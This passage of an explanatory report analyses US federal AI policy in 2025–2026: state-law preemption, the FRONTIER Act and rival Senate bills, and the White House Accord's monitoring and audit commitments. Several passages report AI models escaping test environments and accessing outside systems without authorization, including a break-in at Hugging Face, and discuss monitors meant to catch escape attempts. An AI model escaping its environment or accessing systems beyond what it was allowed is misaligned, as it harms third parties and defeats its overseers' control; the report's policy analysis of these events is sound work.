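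The Senate's rules require a bargain of some kind. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, and Republicans won 53 seats in 2024, so a preemption bill needs at least seven Democrats even if every Republican senator supports it. Republicans in Congress are also not united on preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reported that some activists on the left and the right wanted far-reaching state rules.

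### The 2025 moratorium

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget package, the "big, beautiful bill". The Senate can pass such a package by a simple majority, so Republicans could preempt state AI laws without Democratic votes.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that a single national standard would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", StateScoop reported. But the moratorium would have stopped states from regulating without setting a national standard for frontier safety.

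Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that Congress should not block the states until it passed its own laws to protect children and privacy online. She and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then agreed on a five-year moratorium that let states keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. The deal fell apart within days, and the Senate removed the moratorium, according to techyes' *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*. The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had failed.

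Frontier models were hardly part of this fight. California had not yet enacted SB 53, and Blackburn would accept preemption only with protections for children and artists. In September 2025 Cruz vowed to revive the ten-year ban, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. That autumn, Republican leaders also tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December.

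### What an executive order can do to a state law

Trump signed his own order against state AI laws later that month. It created a task force to challenge them in court and made some federal funding conditional on states not having "onerous" AI laws.

An executive order instructs federal officials. It cannot repeal a state law, and the president's opposition to a law doesn't excuse developers from following it. But an order can direct the Justice Department to ask a court to strike the law down. It can also direct agencies to withhold federal money from the state, if Congress has let them attach conditions to that money, or to issue rules that override the state law, if Congress has given them that power.

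If the Justice Department sued California over SB 53, developers would have to keep following the law unless a judge blocked it. The department would probably argue that the law burdens interstate commerce, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against a California law on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The department might do better by arguing that the law forces companies to speak by making them publish safety policies, though courts often allow factual disclosure rules.

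The task force does not appear to have used either argument against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. After the December order, the Justice Department instead joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law covers AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so a ruling against it would not decide whether a state can require frontier developers to report incidents.

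The threat of lawsuits and lost funding could discourage state legislators even without a court ruling, but New York still completed the RAISE Act in March 2026 and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order, as his office announced in *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

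### The White House's opening offer

The White House (2026) published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of recommendations for Congress, on March 20. The White House asked for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Under the proposal, states also could not penalize a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over how their own governments use AI.

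In return, the White House offered new protections for children, households facing higher electricity bills and people whose voice or likeness AI imitates. It offered almost nothing on frontier safety. The framework would not require developers to test models, report incidents or hire auditors. Its most relevant provision calls for national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models. The framework also opposes "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI.

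If Congress had enacted the recommendations in the White House's AI legislative framework as written, SB 53 would probably have lost most of its force and no federal safety rule would have replaced it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, responded in *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026) that the framework "lacks significant substance". The White House published the framework a few weeks before Anthropic restricted Mythos, when fewer officials saw frontier models as an urgent security problem.

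Blackburn also proposed the broad TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the attempts at a national AI framework. She therefore objected in 2025 more to the terms of preemption than to preemption itself.

### The House bargain

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill preempting state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to support such a bill, according to LawAI. On June 4, two days after Trump signed the voluntary testing order, the pair released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that they wanted comments before formally introducing it. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats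 joined them, Roll Call reported.

The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems, but not how people use them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety policy, release a safety report before deploying a new frontier model, and report accidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists audits among the draft's key provisions. In an op-ed that the law firm quotes, Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties".

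Seven weeks later they introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which deals only with frontier models. It imposes stronger duties than the state laws and divides developers into three tiers, with each tier adding to the duties of the one below. Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no expiry date.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
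|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety policy; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
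| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Retain a government-licensed evaluator that reports at least every six months |

A start-up that earned $20 million a year and spent $400 million a year on AI would have $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over three years. It would count as a large developer under the bill but not under the state laws. A laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would remain in the bill's lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending.

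The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As a result, only Congress could extend the law to equally dangerous models trained with less computation.

The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety policies, whereas the state laws mostly let companies decide what those policies contain. The Under Secretary's office is hard to reconcile with the White House's opposition to a new rulemaking body, although it would be inside an existing department.

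The bill also counts the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have covered the episode in July when OpenAI models escaped a test environment. Penalties can reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a large developer that published its safety policy 60 days late could owe up to $60 million.

### Independent verification

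The bill's largest addition to what state law requires is its licensed evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own policy and the statute. A federal evaluator would also judge whether the policy and the company's safeguards were good enough. It would get unredacted records and examine risks from models the company uses only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

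To pass, a developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that the anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the size and likelihood of each. A model could pass and still be very dangerous. For example, if a model promised $100 billion in benefits and carried a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $50 billion, so the model could pass, even though few people would accept those odds from a power plant. The result also depends heavily on who estimates the benefits, and the developer will usually know the most about them.

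A company would choose its own evaluator and might be tempted to hire a lenient one. To discourage this, the bill requires evaluators to be licensed, sets conflict-of-interest rules, and takes away an evaluator's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill makes evaluators immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. This immunity may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, since a single claim could bankrupt a small firm, but it leaves the Under Secretary as the main check on careless evaluators.

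After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on it. The text does not clearly require the developer to adopt the evaluator's recommendations. It leaves the Under Secretary to set rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

### Stopping a model

Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws gives an official this power. The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". If an attacker could use a model to make a dangerous virus but would need a year to do so, the risk would arguably be present already, even though the harm would be distant. On that reading, the Secretary could act sooner than under the draft that Anthropic circulated in October,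 which was less clear on this point.

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to notify the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. An order served on March 10 would take effect immediately. The company could request a hearing by March 20, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire no later than April 24. To keep the model offline, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings.

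A company could bring a constitutional claim at any time, but no court could hear an ordinary challenge until the final order. The company might therefore lose its best product for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary had been right. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would give fairly broad power to a government that has already used export law to restrict models on disputed evidence. But the power would have limits that the June 12 directive against Anthropic lacked. The Secretary would have to state what the company must do to get the order lifted, send the order to Congress within three days, and show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported it.

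Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June directive, because Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, and Commerce could argue that diversion is a separate ground for restricting them. It is also unclear whether the limit would apply to an informal request like the one that preceded OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6.

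### What the states would give up

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. But a state might argue that the clause does not cover its existing duties because they are not "new."

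Some state powers would survive. Whistleblower protection is not on the list, and the bill has no provisions of its own on the subject, so employees in California and Illinois would probably keep their current protections. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies for breaking the federal rules.

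The bill's timing is also bad for the states, because they would lose enforcement power before some federal requirements applied. Preemption would begin the day the bill became law, since the clause sets no later date, but large developers would have a year to publish a federally compliant safety policy. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California could have to stop enforcing its requirement that day, and the federal one might not apply until March 1, 2028. Developers would have to report on newly released models immediately, but the government would have until late August 2027 to open a channel for incident reports. Very large developers would have a year from the first license to retain an evaluator. Congress could fix most of this by delaying preemption until the federal duties took effect.

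People's views of the exchange depend partly on how much they trust Congress to keep the law current. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Citizen, Encode, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The groups asked for mandatory standards set by the government, independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026).

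The FRONTIER Act's duties are mostly stronger than the states', so the quoted objection does not fit it well. The request for a federal minimum is a more serious problem for the bill. A minimum would let California respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this in the three areas the clause covers, and Congress has so far been slower than California. A company would reply that letting every state add requirements defeats the purpose of one national rule, so the bill's sponsors can't fully satisfy both the companies and those who want a minimum.

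Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have also stressed how few companies it would reach. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from Obernolte's office. Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, and it went to two House committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

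### The Senate's competing bills

Senators took several approaches. One, Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, would make pre-release testing mandatory. Warner introduced it in July and made AI central to his reelection campaign (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). Developers would have to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026).

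The minimum fine would not deter a leading developer. A year of fines at that rate would total $36.5 million, or about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year. Officials could presumably ask for more, because the bill sets only a minimum. Handing over weights would also make the government another target for anyone trying to steal them.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making the Energy Department responsible for evaluating the risks of advanced AI. Their bill would require developers to submit information to the department before deploying an advanced AI system, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), an announcement from Hawley's office. The department would track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. The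 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz chairs that committee, which gives him great influence over which bills it takes up. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

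Cruz was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Sources considered it the only viable option before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had added urgency in early September. Coxon warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity this decade, Gold reported.

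Negotiators considered requiring companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). Stan describes this as a duty of care. It would be stricter than the state laws in one way, because a company could violate the requirement even while faithfully following its own policy, if that policy was careless. It would also be less predictable, since a court or an agency would have to decide afterward what was reasonable. An earlier report, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), said the draft would have involved federal courts.

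The main federal proposals compare as follows.

| | Main duties | Agency | Control over releases | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Safety policy, model reports, incident reports and audits | CAISI receives incident reports | Developer must publish a safety report first | Bars state rules on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | Safety policy, model reports, incident reports, yearly compliance audits and, for the largest developers, licensed evaluators | Commerce, through a new Under Secretary | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new duties in three areas, with no end date |
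| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner, July 2026) | Registration and mandatory government testing | NSA, and a new risk board at NIST | NSA gets the model at least 21 days before release | No preemption reported |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025) | Submission of information for a federal risk program | Energy Department | Developer must submit the information before deployment | No preemption reported |
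| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft (September 2026) | Reasonable precautions against serious harm | Commerce Secretary, with a role for federal courts | Government could block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

### How the September talks stalled

The Senate negotiators had trouble agreeing on the bill's scope. Cruz wrote publicly of addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That would leave out hacking and models that escape their developers' control, the dangers that had alarmed officials over the previous five months. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that disagreements over scope had resurfaced by September 11.

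Other lawmakers wanted much stricter rules. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna of California called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to favor "meaningful action over policy perfection" and to act before it adjourned.

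Trump's opposition to regulation also weakened the talks. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he was still opposed in mid-September. A Republican senator who made concessions to win Democratic votes therefore risked angering the president and still not getting a law passed. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 16 the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

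On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that they were at a standstill. Cruz said that any markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill and vote on it, "would have to be during a lame duck", after the election but before the new Congress begins. He also said he was frustrated by the delay (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The objection on September 29

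That same day, as six companies signed the White House Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Under unanimous consent, a senator asks colleagues to agree to pass a bill immediately, and it passes without a recorded vote unless someone objects. A single objection blocks the request, though the sponsor can make it again later. The Senate uses this procedure for business that nobody opposes, and two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate around that time.

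The Senate never voted on the AI bill, so Cruz's objection does not show that most senators opposed it. After Cruz objected, Thune could still have scheduled the bill for debate, but that would have taken floor time and probably 60 votes. Cruz was also negotiating a rival bill, and letting Warner's through would have weakened his bargaining position. That may be partly why he objected, but this is an inference.

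Warner probably expected the request to fail. It put a Republican on record against an AI safety bill five weeks before an election, which would help a candidate who had made AI a main issue. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after November 3.

### After the election

The election did not resolve the main disagreement. In November, the sponsor of a House bill proposed federal minimum requirements that states could exceed, much as the September coalition had asked. Trump still opposed robust regulation. A federal minimum would give companies less uniformity than they want, and Trump might not sign a bill that imposed strong duties even if it preempted state law.

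The annual defense bill gave Congress another chance to settle the question, since members often attach measures that can't get a vote of their own. But preemption would face the same problem there as in 2025, because the Senate usually needs votes from both parties to pass a defense bill. No agreement on frontier safety had emerged publicly by early December. Many narrower AI bills were also pending, including one on digital impersonation listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), but a ban on impersonation would regulate one use of AI without imposing a general safety requirement.

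This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and start again in committee. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, so the new Congress will be deciding whether to displace three state laws in force instead of one.

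## What did six companies promise in the White House Accord, and can it be enforced?

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor their frontier models, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and report to a committee of independent directors. The accord sets no penalty for breaking these promises and leaves most of the details to the companies. On December 3, the companies agreed to deadlines, starting with December 31. Missing that deadline would not itself break the law, though a company that lied about missing it could get into legal trouble.

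### The incidents before the Accord

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July drew the most attention. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In the spring, officials had mostly worried about hostile users, but these incidents happened while developers or their contractors were testing the models.

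By mid-September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both said AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published on September 22, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm. The midterm elections were six weeks away, and the Senate's talks on a safety bill were failing. The White House then met with the companies' leaders.

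### What the companies signed

The Accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long, with a second page for signatures. President Trump signed it. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon joined the Biden administration's commitments in 2023 but did not sign this one.

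Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord commits each company to four "layers" of controls and audits.

The first layer is a set of controls. A company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during both training and deployment. The Accord's examples of what to watch for are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most demanding promise in the Accord, because a single accidental break-in would seem to violate it.

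The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems. Suppose engineers run a monitor that raises an alarm when a model under test contacts an outside server. The internal team could stage harmless attempts to see whether the alarm goes off and whether anyone responds.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers the choices a company has to make when setting up such a team, including who should do the work, how often, and how much sensitive information they should see. It concludes that auditing individual models gives the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, while auditing a company's systems and management gives broader and more durable coverage. It favors a mix of employees and outside specialists led by an internal chief audit executive. The Accord leaves these choices to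 each company.

For the third layer, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are working as intended.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The board can therefore learn of problems without relying on executives who are eager to launch a product. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received those warnings might have acted on them.

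The committee's independence is limited. Independent directors usually have no job at the company or major business ties to it, but shareholders still elect them, and Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practices. They did not promise to publish audit results, protect model weights, delay a risky release or slow development, although two of the companies' leaders had called for a slowdown that month. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord does not cover publishing models' capabilities or protecting unreleased weights.

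The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and the companies commit to the measures whether or not that happens. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering such a step. The clause is weak evidence of that, since it sets no date and assigns nobody to draft the rules. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported the day after the signing that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

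### The schedule agreed on December 3

The Accord had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met with the six companies on December 3. The White House published the results that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments in the White House statement, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes it. Both articles give the same dates.

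| Deadline | What each company should do | Wording of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The companies agreed to do it |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The companies agreed to do it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The companies agreed to do it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The companies "committed to" it |
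| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | The companies "will aim" to do it |

The board review is the least binding of the five promises, because a company whose committee first met in March could say that it had aimed for January.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have little to check in January. The auditor could help write the standards in the meantime, but would then have to judge its own advice. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

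Each of the six companies sets its own minimum standards, so the standards could differ. Their regular meetings might produce a common minimum, but the schedule does not require one.

### What an audit would establish

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, since the Accord provides no other funding. The auditor must be "independent", but the reported text doesn't define the word. It also doesn't bar a company from hiring an auditor that earns far more by selling the company other services, or from dropping one that reports too many problems. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

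The auditor checks whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to catch half of a model's attempts to leave its test environment. If an auditor stages 100 attempts and the monitor catches 52, the monitor is operating as intended, even though it missed 48. A good auditor would point this out, but the Accord does not require the auditor to judge whether the target was high enough.

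The December statement describes the auditor's job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety". An auditor could take that as permission to assess whether a model is safe, which would be far more useful than confirming that a weak control works as designed. The auditor's contract with the company will probably determine what the auditor assesses, and neither party has to publish it.

The results go to the board committee, and the company does not have to show them to the government, the public or the other signatories. That makes it hard to see how the companies could police each other, as Trump said they would.

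After a bad finding, the committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the company could launch the model while it worked on a fix. A board can order management to delay a product, and a determined committee might persuade the full board to do so, but the Accord does not say when the board should order a delay.

The Accord's audit and the yearly one that Illinois's SB 315 requires from 2028 compare as follows.

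| | The Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026, with no date for a finished audit | Yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Independence | Required but not defined | No financial interest in each other, and a fee that does not depend on the findings |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's controls work as the company intends | Whether the company complied with the statute and its own safety policy |
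| Who sees the result | The board committee | The board is free to see it all, and the public gets a summary and a redacted copy |
| Penalty for hiring no auditor | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Effect of a bad finding on a release | No automatic effect | No automatic effect |

The Accord's two advantages are that it starts a year earlier and directs the auditor to the controls themselves. An auditor who mainly compares a company's conduct with its written policy could fail to notice that a monitor rarely catches anything, because it runs every day as the policy promises.

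The Illinois audit is more dependable in other ways. A company can't quietly skip it, and outsiders will be able to read at least part of the report and compare companies. A developer that leaves the Accord in 2027 will still need an auditor in 2028 to comply with Illinois law.

Illinois could also give parts of the Accord legal force, because the state may accept federal guidance in place of its own rules if the guidance includes independent audits. The Accord is probably too vague to qualify. But if the task force turned it into detailed federal guidance and Illinois accepted it, a developer that chose to follow the guidance would have to meet its terms.

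### A company that hires no auditor

If one of the six companies has not hired an auditor by December 31, outsiders may not know. Under the schedule, the company must announce its roadmap for technical controls, but the reported wording does not require it to name its auditor or confirm that it has one, so a journalist or a member of the task force would have to ask.

If a company broke its promise and the news came out, the government would have trouble suing for breach of contract. An American contract generally needs an exchange, terms clear enough for a court to apply, and an intention to be legally bound. The companies received no stated benefit for signing, and House Speaker Mike Johnson described the document that day as a statement of principles and "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry". A customer would have an even weaker claim, because the Accord promises individual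 customers nothing.

The same promise would be enforceable in an ordinary contract. A bank could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to yearly outside audits, and could then sue if the developer skipped one. Federal agencies could put the same term in their purchasing contracts. They already require the language models they buy to meet the administration's "unbiased AI principles".

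Liability under securities law depends on what the company tells investors. If it meant to hire an auditor when it signed and later changed its mind, its original promise was not a lie. But if it told investors in February that it had carried out the Accord, that would be a false statement of fact. Shareholders could sue for fraud if the statement mattered to a reasonable investor, the company knew or recklessly ignored that it was false, and the shareholders lost money because of it.

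The risk is greater for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, as Anthropic has been preparing to do. Investors who buy in such an offering can generally sue over an important false statement in the registration document without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Fraud rules also apply to privately held companies when they sell shares, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors on the day of the signing.

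Consumer-protection law works in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission has often treated broken privacy promises as deceiving customers. The commission would have a plausible case if the company advertised its model as "independently audited" when no auditor had looked at it. The case would be much weaker if the company said nothing to customers about an audit, because the commission would have to show that they knew about the Accord and cared about the auditor. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws.

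The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, so he should be well placed to notice a missed deadline. Duball observed that Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. This probably matters little here, since Trump was talking about people who misuse models, not companies that break promises.

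California law offers the most direct way to enforce the Accord. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own published safety policy. If a company copied the Accord's audit promise into that policy and then hired no auditor, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company could avoid this by leaving the promise out of its policy or by openly removing it before the deadline.

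WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sensible advice for avoiding lawsuits, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their promises in general terms.

A missing auditor could also count against a company in court after an accident. Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in already allege that OpenAI violated a California computer-crime law. If a model from the hypothetical company broke into a hospital's network in March, the hospital's lawyers could point out that the company had promised an outside check in September and never arranged one. They would still have to prove the rest of their case, but a jury might find the broken promise persuasive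 evidence of carelessness, particularly if the other five companies had kept theirs.

### Political pressure

The administration could punish a company that misses a deadline without enforcing the Accord itself. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and then, in June, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict the company's models. A company that depends on government goodwill might hire an auditor to avoid the risk of similar treatment. But officials have not said they would retaliate for a missed deadline, and doing so would draw attention to the failure of an arrangement Trump has offered in answer to calls for regulation. They may prefer to quietly extend the deadline.

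Congress has less reason to stay quiet, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. WilmerHale expects them to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how federal agencies are handling AI. It also expects lawmakers to look more closely at how developers test models before release and monitor them afterward. A committee could ask all six companies for their auditors' names and copies of the audit reports, and subpoena any company that refused. This could make the audits less private than the Accord suggests, though the committee would not have to publish what it received.

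The firm also expects Congress to look into companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project. The Accord relies on officials to press companies for results, and they may be less strict if some of those companies gave money to a project the president wants.

None of this pressure is predictable. It will probably be strongest after a serious accident, when an audit would be too late to prevent it, and weakest when there has been no accident and a company is quietly falling behind on its commitments.

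### What supporters and critics made of it

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He argued that companies had enough reason to behave because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". He also said the models' complexity made it very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". His remark fairly describes the government's shortage of experts, but the Accord's third layer depends on outsiders being able to examine the models.

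Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that, thanks to the president's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu. Sacks also argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglected security problems, The News International reported. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage has happened. Their objection is strongest for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, where no fine or lawsuit could make up for the harm. The prospect of a lawsuit does, however, give companies a reason to prevent smaller accidents.

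Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg similarly said that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". They probably have different next steps in mind, since Amodei wants binding legislation, while Zuckerberg has mostly proposed voluntary cooperation with the government.

Critics objected most often that a company faces no consequences for ignoring the Accord, a point PYMNTS made in its headline, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). The same complaint applied to the 2023 commitments. Fortune (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Accord is a little better on this point because it makes each company responsible for finding an auditor and a board committee responsible for reading the report.

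Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This may be a more serious problem than the lack of a penalty. If Congress added a $10 million penalty to the Accord, a company could still avoid it by setting modest goals for its controls and hiring an agreeable auditor to confirm that it had met them. A penalty would work better for simple promises, such as having an auditor at all, because anyone could tell whether the company had kept them.

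The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes the middle position that voluntary self-regulation can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight supports it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risks.

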